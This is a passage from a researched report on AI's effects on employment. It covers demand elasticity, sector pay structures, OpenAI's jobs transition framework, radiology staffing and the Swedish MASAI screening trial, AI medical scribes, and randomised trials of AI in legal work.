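(h′/h) × (h′/h)^(−ε) = (h′/h)^(1−ε)

The first term is the labour saved on each unit, and the second is the extra work that customers buy at the lower price.

The team of ten in the earlier example saves 80 of its 400 weekly hours, so each unit of work takes 0.8 times as many hours as before.

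| Price and demand | Extra work sold | People the employer needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price and demand both stay the same | 0% | 8 |
| Price falls by 20%, ε = 0.5 | 12% | 8.9 |
| Price falls by 20%, ε = 1 | 25% | 10 |
| Price falls by 20%, ε = 1.5 | 40% | 11.2 |

If the hours needed per unit of output fall to 0.8 of their earlier level, output per hour rises by 25%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports gains of 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. Those experiments measured particular tasks, so a 25% gain across a whole job would be a large effect.

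### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that wages, working hours and customers' incomes stay the same, that elasticity is the same at every price, and that AI costs nothing. It also assumes that the whole saving reaches the customer, which is often unrealistic. If wages make up half the price and other costs don't change, a 20% saving in labour lowers the price by only 10%. At ε = 1.5, the employer then needs 9.4 people instead of 11.2, and the team grows only if elasticity exceeds about 2.1.

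A single firm can do better than its industry by taking customers from rivals. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), every firm expects this gain from automating, but when all of them do, the gains cancel out. Spending there also depends on workers' incomes, so job losses reduce demand.

Elastic demand creates jobs only if people do the extra work. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) therefore adds a second condition for job growth: technology can't easily replace the human part of the job. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI can fill whole posts. At an elasticity of 1.5, where the formula predicts that the team will grow, human unemployment in the simulation rises by 7.2 percentage points. The rise is below one point only in the runs with elasticities of 4 and 8, which are far higher than most estimates for real services.

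Elasticity also changes as a product gets cheaper. During the nineteenth century, labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the mills hired more people. People who could barely afford clothes bought more of them, and later bought curtains, until most had all the cloth they wanted. By Bessen's rough estimates, the elasticity of demand for cotton cloth fell from 2.13 in 1810 to 0.02 in 1995. Elasticity fell from 3.49 to 0.16 for steel and from 6.77 to 0.15 for cars. Employment in all three industries grew for decades and then shrank, partly because of foreign trade. AI could likewise add jobs to a profession for some years and remove them later.

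Bessen limits the argument to the next ten or twenty years and to jobs that technology only partly automates. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census, elevator operator was the only one that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. Bessen expected AI to follow the same pattern, partly because AI at the time failed badly at many human tasks, but that reason is weaker now.

### How each sector gets paid

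**Law.** A firm that bills by the hour passes the saving on to its clients. A contract that takes ten hours at $300 an hour costs the client $3,000. If AI cuts the work to eight hours, the client pays $2,400, unless the firm raises its rate to $375. At the old rate, the firm needs 25% more contracts to keep its revenue, so it has little reason to adopt AI quickly. With a fixed fee of $3,000, the firm keeps the saving and has a strong reason to use AI, but clients have no reason to order more work until competitors cut their fees. Fixed fees could therefore speed up adoption and, at first, push the team towards eight people.

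As legal work gets cheaper, more of it may also be done outside law firms. After the 2008 financial crisis, businesses relied more on in-house lawyers, and law firms cut staff and changed their pricing, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. AI could make it easier for businesses to keep work in-house. Individuals can also represent themselves. *The New Pro Se* (2026), which analysed about 2.8 million federal civil filings, found that the share of plaintiffs doing so rose from 11.33% before generative AI to 16.94% afterwards. The timing doesn't prove that AI caused the rise, but people can evidently bring more cases without hiring more lawyers.

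**Healthcare.** Insured patients pay only part of the price of their care, so a lower price brings in few extra patients. The RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which assigned American families to insurance plans with different charges, found an elasticity of about 0.2 (usually written as −0.2, because demand rises when the price falls). Dunn found the same elasticity in insurers' claims data in *Health Insurance and the Demand for Medical Care*. With an elasticity of 0.2, the ten-person team would shrink to 8.4.

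Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, sets its own fees. For 2026, it cut the part of the fee that pays for the doctor's own work by 2.5% for most services not priced by time. The law firm Holland & Knight (2025) explains that the cut reflects expected productivity gains from experience, workflows and technology. The American Medical Association counts more than 7,000 affected services, and Becker's Hospital Review's *Physicians criticize CMS’ efficiency adjustment* reports that Medicare expects further cuts every three years. Office visits are exempt, while doctors who provide diagnostic tests and procedures lose the most, according to ACOI, an association of osteopathic internists. The fee falls even for practices that haven't become faster. They may feel pressure to buy AI or cut staff, and they can't expect the lower fee to bring in many more patients.

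Staff shortages make job cuts less likely. Suppose the team of ten has enough patients waiting to keep 12 people busy. At 0.8 of the old hours, this work needs 9.6 people, so almost all the time saved goes into shortening the queue. Radiology seems to be in this position. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* describes a persistent shortage of radiologists and backlogs of more than a month at some hospitals and imaging centres. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Fortune (2026).

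**Finance.** Customers don't pay directly for much of the work inside a bank. The number of compliance checks, for example, depends on transactions and regulations, so it doesn't rise when each check takes less time. If management has already told a department of ten to cut its costs by 20%, AI makes it possible to do the work with eight people. A bank with a target ratio of costs to income has more choice, because it can also meet the target by earning more with the same staff. Demand could grow more for personal financial advice, which many households can't afford now.

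**Design.** Freelance designers often charge by the piece. If a set of banners takes eight hours instead of ten and the client pays the same, the designer earns 25% more per hour. That gain lasts until clients or rival designers notice that the work takes less time. If prices then fall by 20% and ε is 0.5, ten freelancers will have only enough work for 8.9. Each might have about 11% fewer paid hours without any of them losing a job.

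Clients may also make the banners themselves. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found that 16.8% of a random sample of work messages from ChatGPT's business users concerned tasks that traditionally belong to an occupation other than the user's. Demand for images could therefore rise sharply as their price falls without a similar rise in demand for designers.

### Who bears the change

Depending on their contracts, the ten people who save the time may not be the ones who lose work. A collective agreement may require the employer to give notice, offer retraining or reduce posts only as people leave. If posts are reduced only as people leave, the applicants who would have got the next two vacancies lose out instead. Even without such an agreement, reduced hiring can matter more than dismissals. In the simulation in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, reduced hiring accounts for 13.0 of the 21.6 jobs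 lost at ε = 1.5.

An agreement of this kind protects the people who already have jobs, but not necessarily the number of jobs. A staffing ratio like California's gives nurses stronger protection, and a union can try to negotiate one where the state hasn't set one. Law firm partners share the profits, so they can gain from the hours AI saves while the firm hires fewer associates. Freelance designers usually have no notice period, severance pay or collective agreement, and a client who no longer needs them can stop sending work.

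### OpenAI's jobs framework

Richmond (2026) tries to combine exposure, human necessity and demand elasticity in *The AI jobs transition framework*, a report for OpenAI published in April. The report sorts 921 American occupations, with about 148 million jobs, using three questions in order.

1. Can AI do much of the work? Richmond weights the task ratings from *GPTs are GPTs* by the time each task takes. Occupations with low exposure go into "less immediate change", which holds 46% of jobs.
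2. If AI can do much of the work, would it reduce the number of workers needed? In occupations with 12% of jobs, demand would grow enough to make up for the labour saved, and these could "grow with AI".
3. If demand would not grow enough, could the work go on with much less human involvement? Where it could, the jobs are at "high automation risk" (18%). Where a person remains necessary, they "will reorganize" (24%).

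A customer's preference for talking to a person doesn't count as human necessity, so customer service representatives get no protection from it.

OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 estimated elasticity, or how much more of an occupation's output buyers would want over two to three years if its price fell by 10% with no change in quality. Richmond combines the resulting growth in work with the labour saved by a 10% productivity gain to get a net effect on employment.

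The placements below draw on OpenAI's web summary *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) and Kollmeyer's news article *Even OpenAi's top economist thinks the AI job apocalypse is overstated*.

| Occupation | Group | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyers | Reorganise | A person must take responsibility (OpenAI) |
| Accountants | Reorganise | Clients still need human judgment (OpenAI) |
| Financial analysts | Reorganise | Clients still need human judgment (OpenAI) |
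| Graphic designers | Grow | Demand is among the most elastic (Richmond) |
| Nurses | Probably less immediate change | This is where Kollmeyer puts healthcare in general |

It is uncertain which group nurses belong to, because OpenAI also lists "some health-care professionals" among the jobs that could grow. *The AI jobs transition framework for the EU* (Richmond, 2026) rates general care nurses as having a strong physical need for a person and inelastic demand. Those ratings put them in the group facing less immediate change if their exposure to AI is low, and in the group facing reorganisation if it is high. Finance jobs are spread over three groups. For example, OpenAI expects the number of personal financial advisers to grow and some bookkeeping jobs to be at risk.

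### Problems with the framework

The label "reorganize" understates the possible effect on workers. Richmond uses it for jobs where demand won't absorb the productivity gain, so employment may fall even though the occupation survives. These jobs and the high-risk jobs together make up 42% of American jobs, all in occupations where AI would probably reduce the number of workers needed. OpenAI sells AI, so the smaller figure of 18% suits its interests better. Richmond does say plainly that the number of lawyers could fall if each handles more work and demand grows little.

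A more basic problem is that GPT-5.4 estimated both human necessity and elasticity from descriptions of occupations. It was instructed to keep elasticity low where insurance payments, licensing or public budgets limit demand, and to raise it where lower prices would attract new buyers. These rules are sensible, but they build part of the difference between nurses and designers into the method. Richmond calls elasticity the "least directly observed" part of the framework. According to the European report, nobody observed how much of a productivity gain reaches customers as lower prices.

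Richmond considers the estimates largely consistent with published research, but the match is loose. GPT's elasticity estimates for teachers were 0.3 to 0.45, while a Wisconsin study found 0.72, though that study may have measured demand for teachers rather than for teaching. GPT's estimate for home health aides was 0.8, four times the usual figure for medical care. Richmond lists these aides among the least elastic occupations, even though the estimates for teachers are lower and the median in the European report is 0.7. Richmond cites no independent estimate for lawyers or graphic designers, so the prediction that design could grow depends heavily on GPT's judgment.

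Even descriptions of the results differ. OpenAI's web summary describes software developers and teachers as reorganising, whereas Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* describes developers as growing and teachers as among the least affected. The framework doesn't measure bargaining power either, although Richmond names the effect of collective bargaining on AI adoption as a subject for research. The framework also sorts only existing occupations, but about 60% of the jobs that Americans held in 2018 had not been invented in 1940, according to National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs*.

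OpenAI tested the groups against records of ChatGPT use, and reports that use is about three times as high in the jobs at most risk as in those facing less immediate pressure. But use is nearly as high in the growing jobs, where it covers 22.7% of task time, compared with 23.8% in the jobs at most risk. A designer therefore can't tell from high use whether to expect more work or less.

Changes in unemployment don't yet follow the framework's order. Between the first quarters of 2024 and 2026, the unemployment rate rose by 0.6 percentage points among workers in the "less immediate change" group and by 0.3 points in each of the other groups. However, unemployment figures can miss lost work, because a freelancer whose commissions have halved still counts as employed.

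## What has AI done to work and jobs in healthcare?

Radiology, the specialty that interprets X-rays and other scans, has been the standard test case for predictions about AI and jobs for a decade. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do radiologists' tasks better than humans within five years, or ten at most. According to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, he has since said that he spoke too broadly and meant only the analysis of images.

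Hinton's forecast about software has partly come true, since AI now reads screening mammograms about as well as radiologists do in several studies. But his conclusion about jobs was wrong. A doctor who began a five- or six-year radiology residency in 2016 would have finished in 2021 or 2022 and found plenty of vacancies.

### Places, pay and vacancies

Many of the figures in circulation come from one essay, Deena Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* in Works in Progress. It reports a record 1,208 radiology training places in 2025, average pay of $520,000, and radiologists spending only 36% of their time interpreting images. Lustig and Ringland (2025), in *AI & The Future of Work, Part 4*, took the same figures from the blogger Noah Smith, and Gans, in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016*, quotes the essay's passage on places and pay. Neither article is therefore independent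 evidence for the figures.

Mousa describes the 1,208 places as covering all radiology specialties, but the national matching programme's results, reproduced in AuntMinnie (2026), show that they are for diagnostic radiology alone. The pay figure is probably for 2024, not 2025. *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a 2025 average of $571,000, up 9% from the year before, which puts the 2024 average at about $524,000.

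Adding up the matching programme's two entry routes gives these totals for diagnostic radiology:

| Year | Places offered | Places filled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 1,129 | 1,128 |
| 2023 | 1,149 | 1,149 |
| 2024 | 1,162 | 1,158 |
| 2025 | 1,208 | 1,189 |
| 2026 | 1,239 | 1,214 |

Radiology programmes offered 1,478 places in 2026, 5% more than in 2025, according to Radiology Business' *Match Day 2026* (2026). This includes places in interventional radiology, whose doctors carry out procedures guided by scans. But the number of applicants for diagnostic radiology has fallen 15.5% since 2023, according to slides from APDR, the association of radiology programme directors. Some radiologists worry that talk of AI puts students off, but there were still about 2,000 applicants, and programmes filled 98% of their places.

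Employers are short of radiologists too. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports 7,469 job postings in May 2026, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days. The number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10% in ten years, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia. In the United Kingdom, Imperial College London puts the shortfall at 29%, or almost 2,000 radiologists, and cites a forecast that it will reach 39% by 2029.

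The shortage of radiologists is often confused with a shortage of imaging technologists, who operate the scanners. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, points out that the San Francisco Bay Area needs 600 more technologists. That shortage is not evidence about whether radiologists or AI will read the images.

### Why hospitals still want radiologists

One well-supported explanation is that AI does worse in hospitals than in tests. Mousa reports that a model's performance can drop by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from hospitals other than the one that supplied its training data. An earlier generation of software for reading mammograms also did badly in practice. Medicare began paying an extra $7 per screening mammogram for its use in 2001, and by 2010 radiologists used it for about 74% of American mammograms. In a study of 43 clinics, the seven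 that adopted it carried out 20% more biopsies without finding more cancer. Medicare stopped paying extra in 2018. Modern systems have done much better in breast screening, so this explanation will probably apply less to the next decade than to the past one.

Payment rules also keep radiologists involved. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, and some malpractice insurers won't cover a diagnosis that software makes alone. It is uncertain how many jobs depend on these rules. How doctors are paid may also matter. *When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (2026) notes that Danish hospital doctors draw a salary, so they lose no fee when software reports a normal chest X-ray. A radiologist who earns a fee for each reading has more reason to resist such software.

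The most popular explanation is that radiologists do much besides reading scans, as in Garicano's example of a strong bundle. The evidence for this is weaker than its popularity suggests. Lustig and Ringland attribute the 36% figure to "a recent study", but the researchers followed radiologists at three hospitals in 2012. A reader of Mousa's essay pointed out that the working day in that study included meals and personal time. Talking to colleagues took up only 17.8% of the day, and much of the rest was teaching and interventional procedures. Half of American radiologists did no interventional work in 2023, up from a third in 2008, according to Imaging Technology News' *Interventional Radiology Continues to be Increasingly Concentrated Among Fewer Radiologists* (2026). Many radiologists therefore probably spend much more than 36% of their working time reading scans. Herpfer expects doctors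 to spend the time they save on their other tasks. That is plausible but untested, and a hospital might prefer to employ fewer doctors.

Others argue that faster reading increases the number of scans. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General became 27% more productive at reading plain X-rays and 98% more at reading CT scans. Scans per 1,000 insured Americans rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. The wait for a result fell most, from 76 hours to 38 for emergency patients. Shorter waits may explain why demand grew so much, even though insured patients respond only weakly to lower prices. But the productivity figures are from Canada and the scan figures from the United States, and scanners were improving at the same time. The episode is useful only as an analogy for AI.

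Experts also point to an ageing population and wider insurance coverage, which would increase demand with or without AI. The pay-data company Marit Health blames the short supply of radiologists on a 1997 law that froze the number of residency places Medicare funds. Only six of the first 200 places that Congress later added went to diagnostic radiology. A shortage of trainees would keep pay high even if each scan needed less of a radiologist's time.

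AI may also have saved radiologists little time so far. Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that detection and triage software can slow radiologists down, because they have to work out which of its findings are false. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (2026) examined the introduction of AI for detecting blood clots in the lungs. The number of these scans per radiologist rose from 5.3 to 10.4 a month, while the average time per scan stayed at 3.6 hours. An average that long must include waiting, so it doesn't show whether radiologists read the scans faster.

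The number of radiologists has grown, but AI may still have affected jobs, because hospitals might have hired even more without it. Caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, much faster than the number of radiologists, so each radiologist is getting through more work, either with AI's help or by working harder.

### Halving the reading in Swedish breast screening

The best evidence that AI can save radiologists work comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women randomly assigned to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, AI first gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the lower-risk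 mammograms, and two read the higher-risk ones.

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the control group. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next round. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer correctly got a clear result.

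Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* announced these results as "Fewer missed cancer cases", because there were 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20% more, so the trial shows that AI-supported screening is not much worse on this measure and may be better. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

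The 44% reduction is also in the number of readings, not in hours worked. In an interim analysis of about 80,000 women, radiologists did 46,345 readings in the AI group and 83,231 in the control group. The researchers did not measure the time saved. Assuming 50 readings an hour, they estimated it at 4.6 months of one radiologist's work, Springer Medicine reports. At that rate, AI would free less than half of one full-time post for a year in a programme that screens 40,000 women. The saving could be even smaller, because a larger share of the remaining readings are difficult.

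Researchers describe such results in different ways. Jessie Gommers, MASAI's lead author, said the results could justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists, "enabling these experts to focus on other clinical tasks", according to AJMC's *Change is Coming*. Fredrik Strand, who worked on another Swedish study, told AuntMinnie that AI can now "assist and replace radiologist reads for screening mammography".

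A 44% reduction in readings can be described as automation or augmentation. If a clinic screens the same number of women, it needs fewer readings, which a manager could present as automation. If its radiologists do as many readings as before, they can screen about 79% more women, which sounds like augmentation. While radiologists are scarce, as they are in Sweden and Britain, hospitals are more likely to use the time saved to work through their backlogs.

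In *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026) draw different conclusions from the same evidence, each writing a job description for a radiologist in 2035. Korchi expects AI to increase demand for imaging, and therefore for radiologists. Beger expects fewer radiologists, with harder and more responsible jobs. Agten expects the profession to split into a small, well-paid elite, doctors who perform procedures, and a large remote workforce that checks AI's output for little more than a trainee's pay. All three agree that the MASAI trial doesn't settle how many radiologists hospitals will employ, because that depends on whether hospitals use the savings to cut costs or to treat more patients.

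Commercial interests don't clearly explain the disagreement, since both sides have them. Korchi holds shares in many imaging companies and advises several, while Beger, who predicts fewer radiologists, works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging AI.

### Is a doctor with AI better than either alone?

A common argument for keeping doctors involved is that a doctor and AI together do better than either alone. Testing this requires comparing doctors alone, AI alone and the two together, which few trials have done. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the evidence up to August 2026. The table combines two trials from that review with the Swedish mammography study that Strand worked on.

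| Task | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with AI | AI alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding adenomas during colonoscopy (share of patients) | 40.4% | 54.8% | Not tested |
| Working through written cases (median score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Reading screening mammograms | Two radiologists | One radiologist with AI: on a par | On a par |

Sánchez found only one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis. In that trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors six written cases. Half could use only the usual reference sources, and the other half could also use GPT-4. Graders scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing who had used GPT-4. Access to GPT-4 made no clear difference to the doctors' scores, with a confidence interval from 4 points worse to 8 points better. GPT-4 working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who had only the usual sources.

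The trial contradicts the claim that a doctor working with AI always does best, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 could replace a doctor. Somebody had already examined each patient and written down the relevant facts, whereas in practice a patient may not mention the symptom that matters. The sample was also small, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. Newer models may widen the gap, or doctors may have narrowed it by learning to use them better.

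Sánchez suggests that AI helps doctors most when they can check its output easily. A doctor can look again at a suspicious patch on a mammogram in seconds, but checking a full diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. This explanation fits both trials, although neither tested it.

Doctors can also follow bad advice. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Among inexperienced radiologists, the share fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 test suggestions wrong, far more than in normal use, so the results don't show how often this happens in clinics.

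A doctor can also make the result worse by overruling AI. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used past mammograms from 50,000 women at two British centres and replaced the second of two human readers with AI. When AI and the human reader disagreed, a person decided. The people deciding dismissed many of AI's false alarms, but also some cancers it had correctly flagged. Overall, the arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers.

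If AI alone does as well as a doctor with AI, the argument for keeping the doctor has to rest on something other than average accuracy, such as that somebody may need to take responsibility or notice when the software fails. But doctors are not very good at noticing such failures. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. A doctor who sees one alert at a time has little chance of spotting such a pattern. The hospital needs someone to check the software's results across many patients, which is a different job from approving each result.

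### What happens to skill when AI is switched off

In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published the first direct evidence that doctors may get worse at a task after getting used to AI. They studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared the three months before the software's introduction with the three months after, counting only procedures done without it.

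The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points, or about a fifth. Chance alone is an unlikely explanation, but the researchers didn't randomly assign doctors or patients. If doctors tended to save the software for patients who seemed more likely to have adenomas, the remaining patients would have had fewer to find. The season or another change at the centres could also have contributed. Sánchez treats the result as an early signal, and it doesn't show that any loss of skill lasts.

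In the randomised trial in the table above, detection was 14 points higher with AI than without it, so the apparent loss of skill doesn't mean that patients do worse when the software is on. If the loss is real, though, hospitals will depend more on the software, and doctors will be less useful as a backup when it fails. Augmentation would then have made doctors easier to replace, as it did with the perfumers at Symrise, although that happened because the software had learned from them.

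### AI that writes doctors' notes

Ambient scribes are AI systems that listen to a consultation and draft the medical note, which the doctor then corrects. They clearly help doctors rather than replace them, and unlike most office uses of AI, they have been tested in randomised trials.

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at the University of California, Los Angeles, randomly assigned 238 doctors from 14 specialties to Microsoft's DAX Copilot, a rival called Nabla, or no AI scribe. Nabla cut the time doctors spent on notes by 9.5% compared with the control group, and DAX made no significant difference. eMarketer's *AI scribes raise ROI questions after minimal time saved in study* reports savings of 23 seconds per note for Nabla and 5 seconds for DAX. A doctor who sees 20 patients a day would save less than eight minutes a day with Nabla.

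Doctors nevertheless felt less burdened. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* reports that their task-load score fell by 31.7 points with Nabla and 39.9 with DAX, the product that saved almost no time. Perhaps correcting a note is less tiring than writing one, or listening is less tiring without having to type. Doctors also knew whether they had an AI scribe, which may have influenced their answers. The drafts contained some clinically significant errors that the doctors had to correct, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*.

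A second trial introduced an AI scribe to different groups of clinicians at different times, in random order. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a larger saving of about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day, along with less exhaustion. In the largest study, which wasn't randomised, Rotenstein and colleagues compared 1,809 clinicians who adopted AI scribes with 6,772 who didn't. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a review, reports that adopters spent 16 fewer minutes on documentation for every eight scheduled hours. Their total time in the electronic record fell by only 13 minutes, so they may have spent some of the time saved on other parts of the record.

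*Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout* reported the most striking burnout figure, a fall from 51.9% to 38.8% of clinicians after 30 days, but this figure has the weakest support because the study had no control group. People who are struggling often feel somewhat better a month later anyway, and a new tool can temporarily raise their hopes. Rebecca Mishuris of Mass General Brigham, a researcher on the five-centre study, thinks the time savings are too small to fully explain changes in burnout.

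These time savings are unlikely to eliminate many doctors' jobs. Twenty-two minutes is 4.6% of an eight-hour day, so a clinic would need about 22 doctors to free the equivalent of one post. It would also have to combine the scattered minutes into whole appointments, and doctors may prefer to use them to go home on time.

### Transcriptionists, coders, schedulers and claims staff

The same software competes with people whose job is to write the notes. Many emergency departments employ human scribes, who follow doctors and document each visit. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* cites a study of two such departments in which human scribes cut the time doctors spent on documentation by 36%. That is a much larger saving than in the trials of AI scribes, although the settings differ too much for a fair comparison. A hospital might choose the software if it is cheaper, even if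 it saves doctors less time.

Medical transcriptionists are more exposed to AI than human scribes because nearly all of their work is turning doctors' speech into text. Once software does that, most of the remaining work is correcting the result, which the doctor can do. Transcriptionists don't examine patients, and no licence reserves the work for them. In Garicano and colleagues' model, the job is at most a weak bundle of tasks.

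Medical coders translate notes into billing codes for hospitals. They are among the medical records specialists, who had one of the highest observed exposure scores of any occupation in Anthropic's data. In the second trial of AI scribes, notes written with AI also led to more accurate diagnosis codes. If the doctor's software suggests the right code, a hospital needs fewer coders, though it may keep experienced ones for disputed or complicated cases.

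Schedulers and claims staff have a little more protection. A scheduler may have to calm an anxious patient or persuade a surgeon to fit in an urgent case, but many bookings only involve finding a free slot. California's rule on refusals of care doesn't protect the staff who process routine approvals. Even clinicians can lose administrative posts, as the Montefiore nurses did, so a worker's daily tasks matter more than a clinical qualification.

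| Group | What AI can take over | Evidence on jobs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Radiologists | Some of the readings | About 10% more in the United States than ten years ago |
| Doctors in clinics | First drafts of notes | Savings of minutes a day, too small to remove many posts |
| Human scribes and transcriptionists | Most of the job | Trials measured doctors' time, not these workers' jobs |
| Coders | Choosing routine codes | High AI use in their tasks, but this doesn't measure job loss |
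| Schedulers and claims staff | Routine bookings and paperwork | Individual disputes such as Montefiore |

The case that AI replaces clerical staff therefore rests mainly on the kind of work they do. Even a steep fall in the number of transcriptionists wouldn't show how much language models had contributed, because hospitals were already using older speech-recognition software. A better test would compare hospitals that adopted AI scribes at different times and count everyone who works on their records, including contractors. Trials that randomised the introduction of these tools already have the differences in adoption that such a test needs, but not the staff counts.

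## What has AI done to work and jobs in law?

Several randomised trials have tested AI on legal tasks. Like the trials of AI scribes, they measured its effects on the work but not on staffing. Nearly all the participants were law students, so the results apply most directly to junior lawyers.

### Trials with law students

*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) describes the first of these trials, which tested GPT-4. Legal Futures' *AI helps lawyers complete work quicker, study finds* reports that 60 students each drafted a complaint (the document that opens a lawsuit), a contract, part of an employee handbook and a client memo. GPT-4 made them 12% to 32% faster, depending on the task, but improved quality only slightly and inconsistently. Where quality did improve, weaker students gained most.

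A later trial, reported in *AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026), found clearer gains in quality. It tested two newer tools: o1-preview, an early OpenAI model that reasons through a problem before answering, and Vincent AI, which looks up legal sources and bases its answers on them. The six tasks, described in Law360's *Newer AI Chatbots May Improve Law Student Performance*, resemble the work of a first- or second-year associate (a junior lawyer at a firm). The 127 students wrote a client email, a legal memo, a nondisclosure agreement, a motion to consolidate and a persuasive letter about a non-compete clause, and analysed a complaint. Each student did two tasks with each tool and two without AI, and lawyers graded the results blind.

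The table combines Law360's account with LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI Shows Some Models Can Significantly Improve* (2025).

| | o1-preview | Vincent AI | No AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time saved, on five of six tasks | 12–28% | 14–37% | – |
| Quality gain, on four of six tasks | 10–28% | 8–15% | – |
| Cases of invented material | 11 | 3 | 4 |

Neither tool improved the nondisclosure agreement. Most of the gains were in clarity, organisation and professionalism, although o1-preview also deepened the legal analysis on three tasks. Accuracy results were mixed, and Vincent AI lowered accuracy on one task. Invented material was rare in all three conditions. With about 250 pieces of work in each, the difference between three cases and four is too small to be meaningful.

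The published paper also reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% on five tasks, which look too large to follow from these averages. Finishing in 37% less time lets a person do 59% more work. Even adding the largest quality gain in the table brings the total to only about 103%. The researchers may have calculated quality per minute for each student and then averaged the results, so a few very fast students could have raised the average. The time savings are a better guide to staffing, because better-organised memos don't reduce the number of associates a firm needs.

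### Newer models and practising lawyers

In April 2026, Nicholas Bednar, Schwarcz and two colleagues at the University of Minnesota published a trial of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with about 100 students. Those who used it to work out a legal rule from five sources produced work that was 50% to 70% better and finished sooner, according to University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights*. This is a much larger gain than GPT-4 produced, but the trials used different tasks, so they can't show exactly how much the models have improved.

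There is less evidence from practising lawyers. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) summarises a 2025 test by Tan and colleagues in which four intellectual property lawyers saved a lot of time checking dataset licences, but the test did not measure changes in accuracy. LawNext's *AI Tools Match or Exceed Human Lawyers in Contract Drafting Benchmark Study* (2025) compared AI tools with in-house commercial lawyers on identical drafting tasks. Its result is compatible with the finding that the students' nondisclosure agreements did not improve, since a tool that drafts about as well as a person won't necessarily improve that person's draft.

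Wally Boston's *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”* describes a blind study in which 16 American contracts professors compared short answers written by AI and by other professors. They preferred the AI's answers about three-quarters of the time. Some of the answers they preferred may have been wrong, though specialists would presumably notice most serious mistakes.

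AI does worse when an answer has many parts and all of them have to be right. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 413 research questions written by practising attorneys. An answer counted as correct only if it met every requirement, nine on average, and its citations were genuine. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 85.4% of the available points but got only 42.9% of answers completely right. The gap is mostly due to the way chances of error compound across requirements. A model with a 90% chance of meeting each of nine independent requirements will meet all nine only 39% of the time.

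These scores are rising quickly. Zhang, Esposito and Yang (2026), in *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work*, report that the best result on this benchmark had reached 55% by October 2026. On another, made by the legal AI company Harvey, the share of tasks completed in full rose from about 7% in May to 25% in October. But nobody has run a controlled test of human lawyers on Harvey's 1,251 tasks, as *Parthenon Law* (2026) points out, so 25% can't be compared with a human score.

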